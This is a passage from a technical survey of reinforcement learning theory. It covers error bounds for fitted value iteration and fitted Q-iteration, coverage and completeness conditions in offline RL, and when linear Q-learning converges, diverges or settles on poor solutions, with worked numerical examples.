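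The true values are 0, −1, 1 and 0, so e = 1. If the seed states are Toll and Bonus, the first cell's value satisfies W = −1 + 0.9W, so W = −10, as if the agent received a reward of −1 on every step. The second cell's value is +10 by the same calculation. The value of End is wrong by 10, which equals e/(1−γ). At Fork, moving is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9 and staying is worth −18 + 0.9 × 10 = −9. A greedy policy that breaks this tie by staying loses 180, the most the second bound allows.

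If the seeds are End and Fork instead, both cells have value 0, no value is off by more than 1, and the agent moves to End. So the choice of seeds can matter as much as the choice of cells.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy saw a similar effect in Tetris, where they grouped states into cells by the height of the wall and the number of holes in it. A game with 200 squares then has at most 4,221 cells. A hand-written player that used the same two features cleared an average of 31 rows per game. The player produced by value iteration cleared about 32 when the seed states came from the hand-written player's games, but only 11 when they came from artificially generated walls. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the bound on the values is 10,000 times the spread within a cell, which is too loose to predict either score.

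Van Roy later derived performance bounds that improve when states are weighted by how often the resulting policy visits them. That policy is unknown at the start, and taking the weights from the current policy instead removes the convergence guarantee. Gordon shows in *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* that SARSA can oscillate forever even with state aggregation. In his example, the last steps of two paths share one stored value, although the last step costs 1 on one path and 2 on the other. Whichever path looks better gets more visits, which moves the shared value towards that path's last-step cost. The two first choices always have equal expected backups, so random fluctuations keep changing which path looks better. With a fixed exploration policy, the weights stop changing and the values converge.

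Averaging also requires many cells in high dimensions. If V* can change by up to 10 across the unit interval in each coordinate, keeping its variation within each cell below 1 along each coordinate takes about ten cells per dimension, or a million cells in six dimensions.

### Linear fits that are safe without being averages

A linear fit can have some negative weights and still be a non-expansion. It is a non-expansion exactly when, for every state, the absolute values of the weights on the seed values add up to at most 1. For fits that match the backups exactly at chosen representative states, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy allow the sum to exceed 1 as long as it stays below a fixed limit less than 1/γ, because the backup's contraction can offset a small expansion. At γ = 0.9, the sum can approach 1.11. Gaussian bumps meet the condition if they are narrow enough to have little effect at one another's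 centres.

Szita and Lőrincz prevent a linear fit from making value iteration diverge by rescaling the fit's coefficients. They designed the method for factored MDPs, whose states consist of many variables that each depend on only a few others. If every feature also involves only a few variables, a backup can be computed without listing all successor states, and their bound on the number of random seed states grows roughly with the square of the number of variables.

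In the counterexample, the least-squares weights add up to 0.6 for state 1 and 1.2 for state 2. Multiplying the fit by 5/6 reduces the larger sum to 1. With ε = 0, each round then multiplies w by γ instead of 1.2γ.

Shrinking every fit introduces a bias, even if the features can represent V* exactly. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of −8 and state 2 a reward of 2, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0. The true values are 10 and 20, so w = 10 is exact. Plain least squares has its fixed point at w = 10, but any error in w grows by 8% per round. The rescaled fit converges to the solution of w = (−4 + 5.4w)/6, which is w = −6.67, giving values of −6.67 and −13.33. The error in state 2 is 33.3. This equals the bound, because one rescaled fit of the true values is off by 3.33, and 3.33/(1 − 0.9) = 33.3.

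Lizotte instead searches for the safe linear fit closest to least squares. The search depends only on the features of the seed states, so it runs only once. In a regression test on 25 noisy points from a cubic curve, the root-mean-square error was 6.7 for least squares, 13.6 for the safe fit and 16.5 for a version restricted to non-negative weights. Allowing negative weights recovers some accuracy, but the error is still about twice that of least squares.

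Proving convergence by contraction requires the distance between any two inputs to shrink, so limiting only the size of the fitted values is not enough. Szita and Lőrincz also consider least squares under the constraint that no fitted value exceeds the largest target in absolute value. This keeps the iterates bounded, but Lizotte points out that a fit whose coefficients depend on the targets can still increase the distance between two inputs. Szita and Lőrincz also state that minimizing the sum of absolute errors never increases the largest value, but this is false in general. With feature values (1, 1, 1.5) and targets (1, 1, 0), the best weight is 1, and the largest value rises from 1 to 1.5.

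*Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* (2020) proposes a compromise between linear fits and interpolation. Its algorithm combines action values estimated at a set of anchor states, which is meant to keep the compactness of a linear function while limiting how much each round amplifies errors.

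## How large is the error of fitted value iteration on finite data?

Fitted value iteration converges when the fit is an averager, but ordinary least squares and neural networks are not averagers. Munos and Szepesvári allow almost any kind of fit. They bound how much worse than optimal the greedy policy can be after K rounds on finite data, even if the values have not converged.

In each round, their algorithm draws N seed states from a distribution μ and computes a target for each with the empirical Bellman operator, using M sampled successors per action. It then fits a function from a class F to the N targets by minimising the sum of the pth powers of the absolute errors.

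When p = 2, the fit is least squares. The state space can be infinite, but the number of actions is finite, and no function in F may exceed V_max, the largest value the rewards could produce.

### The terms of the bound

The theorem measures errors by weighted averages instead of the maximum. The norm ‖g‖_{p,μ} is the pth root of the average of |g(s)|^p over states drawn from μ. A second distribution, ρ, describes where the final policy starts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the greedy policy π_K for the last fitted function satisfies

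‖V* − V^{π_K}‖_{p,ρ} ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × C^{1/p} × (d + e) + a term of order γ^K V_max.

The last term, the starting error, is the remaining influence of V₀. At γ = 0.9, with values between 0 and 10 and V₀ = 0, it is at most 200 × 0.9^(K+1), which falls below 0.1 after 72 rounds.

The inherent Bellman error d is measured here in the μ-weighted norm. It depends only on the function class, the decision process and μ, so more data does not reduce it.

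The estimation error e comes from using finitely many samples. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is of order

(D/N)^{1/(2p)} + (1/M)^{1/2},

where D measures the capacity of F and is about the number of features for a linear function. Suppose that p = 2 and each round can afford n = N × M successors per action. The best split then makes N grow as n^{2/3} and M as n^{1/3}, and e falls as n^{−1/6}. Halving it takes 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times in a similar bound for ordinary regression. The extra samples reduce the upward bias of a maximum over noisy averages, which more seed states alone cannot do.

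The concentrability coefficient C measures how well the seed states cover the states that policies reach later. Start from ρ and follow any sequence of m policies. Let c(m) be the largest possible ratio between the probability of being in some state after those m steps and that state's probability under μ. Then

C = (1−γ)² Σ m γ^{m−1} c(m),

with the sum over m = 1, 2, and so on. The weights (1−γ)² m γ^{m−1} add up to 1, so C is an average of the ratios c(m).

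Suppose the two-state example starts in state 1 and half the seeds fall in each state. Always playing safe keeps all the probability in state 1, so c(m) is 2 for every m, and C = 2. If only 1% of the seeds fall in state 2, C rises to 98, and for p = 2 the factor C^{1/2} rises from 1.4 to 9.9. With no seeds in state 2, C is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### How an error reaches the final policy

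Averaging over successors never increases an error measured in the maximum norm, so the earlier bound for slightly wrong backups needed no coefficient. Averaging can increase an error measured in the μ-weighted norm, because an error in a state that is rare under μ barely affects that norm but matters a great deal if the policy often visits the state.

The proof therefore follows each error through the process. Let ε_k = TV_k − V_{k+1} be the error made in round k, let π* be an optimal policy, and let π_k be greedy for V_k. Because T takes a maximum over actions, TV_k ≥ T^{π*}V_k and TV* ≥ T^{π_k}V*. Together with V* = TV*, these inequalities give

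γP^{π_k}(V* − V_k) + ε_k ≤ V* − V_{k+1} ≤ γP^{π*}(V* − V_k) + ε_k,

where P^π averages over the successors under policy π. The maximum has disappeared from both sides, leaving only averages, and a chain of averages is again an average over the states that some sequence of policies reaches.

An error made j rounds before the end can cause the final policy to choose a poor action i steps after the start, for any i ≥ 0. This effect has weight γ^{i+j}, and the proof averages the error over states that lie m = i + j steps from the start. Each m can arise in m ways, which explains the factor m in the formula for C. By the definition of c(m), the average of |ε_k|^p over those later states is at most c(m) times its average under μ. Taking the pth root at the end turns C into C^{1/p}.

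### Testing the bound with numbers

At γ = 0.9 the multiplier 2γ/(1−γ)² is 180. If p = 2, C = 10, the inherent Bellman error is 0.01, and data and rounds are unlimited, the bound on the loss is 180 × √10 × 0.01 = 5.7. This guarantee is weak if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no policy can then lose more than 10. The bound falls below 1 only if the inherent Bellman error is below about 0.0018. The earlier maximum-norm bound of 1.8 is smaller because it applies only when the error is at most 0.01 in every state.

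The explicit sample sizes are much less practical. Munos and Szepesvári give a formula for the N and M that keep the estimation error of a single round below a chosen level. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, two actions and the same range of values, the formula gives more than 3 × 10^18 seed states and about 400 million successors for each action at each state. The theorem is useful mainly for showing what the loss depends on and that the sample size grows polynomially in 1/ε and the capacity of the function class.

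Their experiment uses a much easier problem, in which an owner decides when to replace a product such as a car. The state x is the product's accumulated use. Keeping the product costs 4x in maintenance, replacing it costs 30, and each step adds a random amount of use that averages 2. With γ = 0.6, the optimal policy replaces the product once x exceeds 4.87. The exact value falls from −18.7 for a new product to −48.7 at that threshold and stays constant beyond it. Seeds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, so a uniform bound on the transition density gives a coefficient of 5. Because the horizon is short, the error bound multiplies the inherent Bellman error by only 17.

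Munos and Szepesvári fitted polynomials to 100 seed states with 10 successors per action, for 20 rounds. As the degree rose, the error in the values first fell, because the polynomials could represent the backups better, then rose because they overfit. Using 1,000 seeds or 100 successors per action reduced the overfitting. They plotted the error in the values because the greedy policy's loss vanished too quickly to be interesting.

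A second experiment compared fresh samples with reused ones. One version drew 10 new successors per action in each of 10 rounds, and the other drew 100 once and reused them in every round, so both needed the same number of simulator calls. Over 50 runs with polynomials of degree 5, reuse lowered the variance considerably and hardly changed the bias. The theory predicts this advantage when the number of rounds exceeds a measure of the function class's capacity. Since the best number of rounds grows like 1/(1−γ), reuse should help most at long horizons.

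### Fitted Q-iteration on a fixed data set

Fitted Q-iteration needs no simulator. It takes n stored transitions (s, a, r, s′) and repeatedly regresses the target r + γ max_b Q_k(s′, b) on the pair (s, a). One next state per pair is enough, because sampled backups of a fixed Q_k are unbiased and least squares estimates their average.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the method for a finite class F and independent pairs drawn from μ. They assume that F is complete, meaning that the backup of every function in F is also in F, so the inherent Bellman error is zero. In the limit of many rounds, the policy then loses at most εV_max with probability 1 − δ if n is of order

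C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

C is now the largest ratio between the probability of a state-action pair under any policy at any time and its probability under μ. For γ = 0.9, C = 10, a million functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 170 million transitions, times an unstated constant. The formula does not include the number of states. The result also holds if the fitted functions oscillate forever, which can happen when finite data make the fit inexact.

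Chen and Jiang prove that the coverage condition is necessary. Without restrictions on the dynamics, some MDPs need exponentially many samples even with the most favourable data distribution. The hidden-leaf problem from the discussion of sparse sampling illustrates why. A binary tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, so some leaf receives at most a millionth of the data, whatever μ is. A policy that always reaches that leaf then makes C at least a million.

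### Why a richer class can be worse

In supervised learning, adding functions to a class can only bring it closer to the target. Completeness behaves differently, because every added function has a backup that the class must also represent. The process without rewards from the previous section shows both directions at γ = 0.9:

| Class | Inherent Bellman error |
|---|---|
| The zero function only | 0 |
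| All multiples of (1, 2) | Infinite |
| Multiples of (1, 2) with weights between −1 and 1 | 0.58 |
| All tables | 0 |

The first class is complete because the backup of zero is zero. The third class meets the theorem's requirement that functions be bounded, but its error is far too large for a useful guarantee. All four classes contain the true values.

Munos and Szepesvári identify a case in which a rich class does help. Suppose that the rewards and transition probabilities change with the state at rates of at most L_r and L_P per unit of distance. The backup of any function bounded by V_max then changes at a rate of at most L_r + γV_max L_P, even if the function is very rough. All such backups therefore belong to one fixed set of smooth functions. A class has a small inherent Bellman error if it approximates every function in this set well, as polynomials of high enough degree do when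 their values are cut off at ±V_max.

Even for smooth problems, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with dimension. Munos and Szepesvári cite a result of Chow and Tsitsiklis that some smooth problems in D dimensions require on the order of 1/ε^D queries for accuracy ε. For ε = 0.1 in six dimensions, that is a million queries, ignoring constants.

### Representing the true values is not enough

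Realizability, the condition that F contains Q*, is weaker than completeness. Adding functions to F can never break it, and supervised learning needs no stronger condition on the class. Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability cannot replace completeness on a fixed data set, even with good coverage. They could not prove this, but they showed that two general ways of trying to prove it must fail. They also found that a learner that fits a whole model of the process needs only polynomially many samples if its class contains the true model.

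Two later papers prove lower bounds for any algorithm that learns from a fixed data set. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study evaluating a given policy with linear functions. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study finding a good policy and settle Chen and Jiang's conjecture. Both papers assume that F contains the action values of every policy, which is a stronger assumption than realizability.

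| Setting | Class | Coverage | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation with linear functions | Linear in d known features | The average of φφᵀ has no eigenvalue below 1/d | Exponential in the horizon |
| Control, any data distribution | Two functions | C at most 16 | Order S^{1/3} |
| Control, data from a mixture of policies | Two functions | C at most a chosen limit B ≥ 64 | Order of the smallest of S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{B/32} and 2^{1/(1−γ)} |

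The control results hold for MDPs with two actions and up to S states, for any S ≥ 9 and any γ between 1/2 and 1. With fewer samples, every algorithm loses at least a fixed amount on some MDP in the family. When the data distribution is arbitrary, this amount is a constant fraction of the horizon 1/(1−γ).

The linear result depends on a weak form of coverage, in which the data include every direction in feature space but not necessarily every state that a policy reaches. Suppose that state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2, which gives an unknown reward r forever. At γ = 0.9, state 2 is worth 10r and state 1 is worth 9r, so a single feature equal to 0.9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 represents the values exactly for any r. If all the data come from state 1, they cover the only feature direction but contain no information about r. Foster and colleagues report that this kind of coverage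 can fail with only two states, even with unlimited data.

Wang and colleagues trace their result to errors that grow geometrically as a method extrapolates from one step to the next. Errors also grow this way in the previous section's counterexample when state 1 is the only seed. At γ = 0.9, each round multiplies an error by 1.8, so 20 rounds multiply it by about 130,000. The counterexample only concerns repeated regression, whereas the theorem of Wang and colleagues rules out every algorithm.

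Foster and colleagues derive their hardness result from the opposite problem, which they call over-coverage. In their first construction, the data include states that no policy can reach in the true MDP. These states do not matter for control, but they create misleading correlations that leave the learner unsure of the dynamics. If S is 10^18, the bound is on the order of a million samples, so hardly any state would appear twice and the learner could not estimate each state's transitions separately.

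The second construction applies to data collected by running policies, which never visit unreachable states. It uses states that policies reach often at some time steps and rarely or never at others. The resulting bound is weaker in practice than it first looks, and does not rule out efficient learning from policy data when coverage is good or the horizon is short. At γ = 0.9 the term 2^{1/(1−γ)} is only about 1,000, and 2^{B/32} reaches a million only if the limit on C is about 640.

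Foster and colleagues note that the same two assumptions suffice for approximate policy iteration if the learner can run new simulations from states drawn from μ. The learner can then measure a policy's returns directly instead of building targets from its own estimates.

### Measuring how badly completeness fails

A learner can still solve a range of problems between exact completeness and these worst cases. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) analyses these problems for a method that searches directly for a function f close to its own backup.

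Minimising the average squared gap between f and its sampled targets penalises randomness in the targets as well as error in f. In the two-state example, the noise of ±1.64 in the targets for risk gives an average squared gap of 2.7 even at Q*. The minimax estimator subtracts the smallest average squared gap that any function in F achieves against the same targets. This removes the noise, but it also subtracts the part of the backup that F cannot represent.

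Zanette's incompleteness factor β is the largest fraction of a function's Bellman error, the distance from the function to its own backup, that no member of F can represent. It is 0 for a complete class and at most 1. If a finite class F contains the true action values of the policy, the error in the estimated value at the start state is at most

1/(1−γ) × 1/(1−β) × √(C ln(|F|/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C compares the Bellman errors under the evaluated policy with those in the data. The inherent Bellman error no longer appears as a permanent error. Incompleteness makes learning slower, but with enough data the error still goes to zero as long as β < 1.

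In the process without rewards, take the class of all multiples w(1, 2), with equal weights on both states and γ = 0.9. The mean squared Bellman error is 0.34w², and 0.324w² of this comes from the part of the backup that the class cannot represent. The estimator minimises the remaining 0.016w² and so finds the correct w = 0. Here β is 0.976, which multiplies the error bound by 42 and the required number of samples by about 1,800. The data are enough to identify the answer even though the inherent Bellman error is infinite and fitted value iteration diverges.

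The lower-bound constructions correspond to β close to 1, where several functions may each equal the best fit to their own backups. Zanette's guarantee covers fitted Q-iteration only when that method converges, and no known general algorithm finds the minimax solution efficiently.

### Reweighting the regression

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, keep the repeated regressions and change only the weight of each data point. Their method evaluates a fixed policy. Start in a state from the data, follow the policy, and after each step continue with probability b. The resulting distribution d_b over state-action pairs is the discounted occupancy, and the regression weights each pair by its probability under d_b divided by its probability in the data.

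The proof adapts the argument for on-policy TD. Following the policy for one step from d_b produces a distribution that is at most 1/b times d_b everywhere, so averaging over successors increases the weighted norm by at most a factor of 1/√b. A backup followed by a fit therefore multiplies distances by at most γ/√b, which is below 1 when b > γ². Choosing b = γ gives a factor of √γ, or 0.949 at γ = 0.9.

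On the same process, with equal amounts of data from both states and b = 0.9, state 1 receives a weight of 0.1 and state 2 receives 1.9. Each round then multiplies w by 0.91, compared with 1.08 for the unweighted fit.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the weights. The data must cover the states that the policy visits, and consistency is guaranteed only if one function class contains the true action values and another contains the true weights. The assumption about the weights supplies the extra structure that the lower bounds show is necessary. Errors in the weights matter only to the extent that F cannot represent the backups, so they have no effect under completeness. The theory also requires F to be convex, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size.

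An experiment on a randomised version of CartPole, a pole-balancing task, used 50 data sets of 25,000 transitions each. Using estimated weights reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15 and improved 44 of the 50 estimates. The gain is modest compared with the change from divergence to convergence in the small example, presumably because the unweighted method was already stable enough to give usable estimates on CartPole.

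### Collecting data instead of accepting it

A learner that chooses its own actions can avoid the lower bounds for fixed data. In *Frozen Policy Iteration*, Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) assume that every policy's action values are linear in d known features. They also assume that episodes last H steps and transitions are deterministic, but they allow random start states and rewards.

At each state, their algorithm checks whether earlier data determine the values of all actions accurately. If so, it acts greedily, and otherwise it tries an action whose value is still uncertain. After the episode, it finds the last state-action pair on the path whose value was uncertain and stores the total reward from there to the end. After that pair, the path passed only through well-explored states, where the algorithm freezes the policy. Since transitions are deterministic, a later visit to that pair would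 lead along the same path, so the stored total remains a valid sample even after the policy has changed elsewhere.

Over T episodes, the total loss relative to the optimal policy is at most of order dH³√T, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, with d = H = 10 the bound falls to an average loss of 1 per episode after about 10^8 episodes. Earlier methods for this setting needed either a simulator that could return to visited states or computations that are intractable in general. The argument does not extend directly to random transitions, because a repeated action could then lead to a poorly explored state where the policy has since changed.

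### Relaxing coverage

Coverage is hard to define when an action is a function, such as the curve of a motor's torque over a time interval. Random curves have no ordinary probability density, so coverage cannot be measured by the usual ratio of densities, and a smooth curve chosen by the learner may lie some distance from every recorded curve.

Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, compare prediction errors instead. They require that a small error η on the recorded actions implies an error of at most order η^ϑ on the actions that smooth policies choose, for some ϑ between 0 and 1. In their two-state example ϑ is 8/9, even though every action the smooth policies choose lies a positive distance from the recorded ones. The loss in this example falls as n^{−2/9} for n transitions, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes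 about 23 times as much data.

The general bound is the sum of the value lost by restricting policies to a smooth class, the errors in fitting values and improving policies, and what remains of the initial error after K rounds, which is of order (γC_B)^K. C_B is an upper bound on how much one transition can amplify an error, and the main theorem requires γC_B < 1. At γ = 0.9, one transition can therefore amplify an error by at most about 11%.

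In a pendulum task, increasing the data from 2,000 to 32,000 transitions raised the normalised value of policies that chose torque curves from 0.587 to 0.702. Policies restricted to constant torques improved only from 0.531 to 0.560. The experiment supports using curves but does not test all the theorem's conditions, such as the requirement that the fitted class approximate the Bellman targets well, including at actions far from any in the data.

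## Does Q-learning with a linear function converge?

Q-learning with a linear function does not converge in general. Under a fixed behaviour policy, it can diverge even with a single weight. If the behaviour policy mostly follows the current estimates, the weights stay bounded, but they can settle on values that give a poor policy, even when the features can represent Q* exactly.

The method combines linear TD(0) with the Q-learning target. Each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a), and its estimated value is Q_θ(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the learner updates

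θ ← θ + α φ(s, a) [ r + γ max_b φ(s′, b)ᵀθ − φ(s, a)ᵀθ ].

If pair (s, a) makes up a fraction d(s, a) of the data, the average direction of the update is

g(θ) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a) [ (TQ_θ)(s, a) − Q_θ(s, a) ].

As in the ODE method, the weights approximately follow dθ/dt = g(θ) when the steps are small. They can converge only to a point where g(θ) = 0, and this equation is the projected Bellman equation with the control backup T.

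### No solution, one or two

For policy evaluation, this equation is a single linear system, Aθ = b. In control, the maximizing actions depend on the weights. The weights that share a greedy policy π form a region in which g(θ) = b − A_π θ, where A_π is the average of φ(s, a)(φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π(s′)))ᵀ. Each region therefore has its own linear system, and a solution to that system solves the full equation only if it lies in the region. As a result, the full equation can have no solution, one or several.

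*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) works out the cases for one non-negative feature and a fixed behaviour policy. The paper uses costs and a minimum, while this section uses rewards and a maximum. Let R be the average of φ(s, a)², and let R₊ be the average product of φ(s, a) and the largest feature value in the next state. When θ > 0, the greedy action is the one with the largest feature value, so g has slope γR₊ − R. When θ < 0, the smallest feature value replaces the largest in this calculation, and the slope is always negative.

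| Slope for θ > 0 | Average of φr | Solutions | Average motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Any | One | Converges from every start |
| Positive | Negative | Two, one on each side of zero | Converges to the negative one, or diverges from starts above the positive one |
| Positive | Positive | None | Diverges from every start |

(Their printed statement interchanges the last two sign conditions, but the cases they plot agree with the table.)

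A process with one state and two actions produces all three cases. Both actions give the same reward and return to the same state. Their features are 1 and 2, and the behaviour policy chooses each with probability 1/2. Then R = 2.5 and R₊ = 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the slope is positive whenever γ exceeds 5/6.

- At γ = 0.9 with a reward of 1, g(θ) = 1.5 + 0.2θ for positive θ. This is never zero, and the weight grows forever although both actions are worth 10.
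- With a reward of −1, the solutions are θ = −1.30 and θ = 7.5. The first is stable but gives values of −1.3 and −2.6, when both actions are worth −10. From any start above 7.5 the weight diverges.
- At γ = 0.8 with a reward of 1, the only solution is θ = 15, which gives values of 15 and 30 when both actions are worth 5.

### Conditions that guarantee convergence

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gives an early sufficient condition for convergence, stated here as in the corrected version. For every direction v in weight space, the average of (vᵀφ)² over the behaviour policy's actions, where φ is the feature vector, must exceed 2γ² times its average over the greedy actions in the same states, by a fixed margin. This must hold for the greedy policy of every possible θ.

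The proof compares two solutions of the differential equation that start from different weights. The features of the actions taken reduce the distance between the solutions, while the features of the greedy action in the next state can increase it. The condition ensures that the first effect is stronger, so the solutions approach each other exponentially fast and the equation has a single equilibrium.

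Melo and colleagues call the condition quite restrictive. If all actions have features of the same length, it requires γ < 1/√2, an effective horizon of at most 3.4 steps. For a table with two actions per state, the limit is even stricter, γ < 1/2, because a fixed policy cannot take both actions more than half the time. Tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1, so failing the condition is weak evidence that a method will diverge. In the one-state example, the condition requires γ < 0.56, while the true threshold is 0.83.

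Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, give a condition that covers tables. For every greedy policy π, each diagonal entry of A_π must be positive and larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In a table, the diagonal entry for (s, a) exceeds that sum by (1−γ)d(s, a). With a fixed sampling distribution, the condition guarantees a unique solution and convergence to it with probability one. The condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows, because each row then has more entries in the sum. One of their examples shows that the limit's greedy policy may be suboptimal.

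### Following the current estimates keeps the weights bounded

The one-state example diverges because every target uses the feature 2, while half the updates are for the action with feature 1. A learner that usually takes the greedy action reduces this mismatch. If it picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts greedily, the slope of g for positive θ becomes −0.4 + 0.6ε, which is negative for ε below 2/3. At ε = 0.1 and a reward of 1, the weight converges to 5.7.

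Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proves a general result of this kind. If the target used the action that the learner takes next, the average update would be on-policy TD for the current policy. By the earlier argument for on-policy data, the part of the update that grows with the weights would then point towards the origin. The rewards add only a bounded term, so the whole update would point inward once the weights are large. Q-learning uses the maximum over actions instead, which differs from the value of the next action mainly when the learner explores, so the exploration rate has to be small.

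The theorem also needs a policy that changes smoothly with the weights. Meyn's learner explores with probability ε and otherwise chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(κQ_θ(s, a)/‖θ‖), with ‖θ‖ replaced by a constant when the weights are small. A large κ makes this choice nearly greedy. Dividing by the length of θ means that doubling large weights leaves the policy unchanged. If κ is large enough, pure exploration covers all feature directions, and

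ε < (1−γ)²/((1−γ)² + γ²),

then the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound with probability one, and the projected Bellman equation has at least one solution. The limit on ε is 10% at γ = 0.75, 1.2% at γ = 0.9 and 0.01% at γ = 0.99.

These limits look conservative. Meyn ran a control version of Baird's counterexample in which the learner acted randomly half the time. The weights converged at γ = 0.95, where the formula allows only about 0.3% exploration. They diverged at γ = 0.99, and smaller exploration rates restored convergence. But a tiny ε also brings the weakest pull towards the solution close to zero, which can make learning slow and noisy.

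Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, add a rate for the same kind of behaviour policy, without changing the update. With step sizes of α/(t + t₀), sufficiently small ε and sufficiently large κ and t₀, they show that after an initial period

E‖θ_t‖² ≤ C₁‖θ₀‖²/(t + t₀)^{C₂α} + C₃.

The first term is the influence of the initial weights, which decays as a power of t. For step sizes that shrink like 1/t^ξ, with ξ between 1/2 and 1, it decays faster than any power of t. The constant C₃ does not shrink as t grows, so the theorem bounds how far the weights can be from the origin on average but does not show that they converge. When the Q-values are stored in a table, the same technique proves convergence to Q*.

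Mehta and Meyn show that with one feature, under Meyn's policy, the weights converge if they stay bounded. The limit is one of finitely many solutions, and it may differ from run to run. With two features, existing theory cannot rule out that the weights circle forever.

### Two stable solutions with perfect features

Q-learning with a linear function can fail to converge to Q* even when the features can represent it. Mehta and Meyn give a counterexample with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. It uses costs, so smaller values are better. The first feature is Q* itself, and the second is the optimal action-value function for a different set of costs, so the weights (1, 0) give Q* exactly.

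The two sets of costs agree on one action in each state and differ on the other:

| State and action | True cost | Cost behind the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, action 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| State 0, action 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 |
| State 1, action 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 |
| State 1, action 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The optimal policy takes action 1 in both states. At the weights (0, 1), the greedy policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and these are the two pairs on which the costs agree. The data generated by this policy therefore fit the wrong costs perfectly, and the weights stay where they are. Near each of the two solutions the greedy policy is constant, so Q-learning behaves like on-policy TD and both solutions are stable.

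With a little exploration, the wrong solution still exists but moves. For κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, it lies at (0.0076, 0.9942). Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from the weights (0.5, 0.6), with 5,000 steps per run. They chose this starting point so that the runs would split about evenly between the two solutions, and the runs did. Solving for the value of the wrong policy gives a discounted cost of 6.56 from state 0, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

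A fixed random behaviour policy that ignores the weights succeeds here. It tries all four pairs often enough to reveal the wrong costs, and the average motion leads to (1, 0) from every starting point. But a fixed policy also caused divergence in the one-state example, and Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why one works here. They suggest running the algorithm several times, estimating the performance of each resulting policy and keeping the best.

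### Greedy actions that keep switching

An ordinary ε-greedy policy changes abruptly when a different action becomes greedy, so g can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. Suppose the two actions in the one-state process have features 1 and −1, and each gives a reward of −1. If θ is positive, the first action is greedy and supplies most of the data. Its rewards are lower than predicted, which pushes θ down. Once θ is negative, the second action is greedy and its rewards push θ up. The updates drive θ towards zero from both sides, and the greedy action keeps switching.

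Neither region contains a solution. Meyn shows that, for small enough ε, a solution always exists if the greedy policy is allowed to choose randomly between tied actions. In this example, that solution is θ = 0 with both actions equally likely.

Linear SARSA behaves the same way in this example, and Gordon's oscillating SARSA example from the section on fitted value iteration has a similar cause. Melo and colleagues prove that linear SARSA converges with probability one if the policy keeps exploring and changes slowly enough as the weights change. They note that Gordon's example violates the second requirement. Any learner whose exploration fades to zero also violates it, because its policy approaches the greedy one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the GLIE schedules that make tabular SARSA optimal.

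The exploration rate can even change how many solutions the projected equation has. Lim and Lee describe a one-state problem with rewards of 0.5 and 0.48 and γ = 0.99, in which the learner uses the ε-greedy policy for both its actions and its targets. Depending on ε, the equation has zero, one or several solutions. In another problem, with rewards of −0.1 and −0.78 and the usual greedy target, the equation has only one solution when ε is below about 0.1, and its greedy policy is suboptimal. More exploration adds a second solution whose greedy policy is optimal, but that solution is unstable, so Q-learning cannot converge to it.

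### How projected value iteration differs

Projected value iteration is fitted value iteration with a linear least-squares fit, here applied to action values. It has the same solutions as linear Q-learning. As with TD(0), however, either method can converge where the other diverges. Lee and Lim (2026) illustrate this in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* with two examples that have zero rewards, one action and γ = 0.9. The correct weight is zero in both, and the last two columns show the factor by which each method multiplies the weight on average.

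| Example | Step size | Projected value iteration | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states with features 1 and −10, both leading to the second; 99% of data from the first | 0.1 | −4.03 | 0 |
| One state with feature 10, leading to itself | 0.5 | 0.9 | −4 |

In the first example, a full fit overshoots zero and lands four times as far away on the other side. Q-learning moves in the same direction but stops exactly at zero. In the second, the full fit converges steadily while Q-learning overshoots.

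The second example is weaker evidence of a difference between the methods, because Q-learning's factor is 1 − 10α in both examples. Any step size below 0.2 would make it converge in either, whereas no step size helps in Baird's counterexample. All of these examples have only one action, so the maximum has no effect, but Lim and Lee also found cases in both directions with two or more actions.

### The joint-spectral-radius test

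Lee and Lim also give a convergence test that handles the changing greedy policy. If we apply one average Q-learning update to each of two weight vectors, the difference between their maximum action values in every next state lies between the smallest and largest differences for a single action. It is therefore a weighted average of those differences, as if a random policy had chosen the action. So the update multiplies the difference between the two weight vectors by a matrix I − αA_π for some deterministic policy π, or by an average of such matrices.

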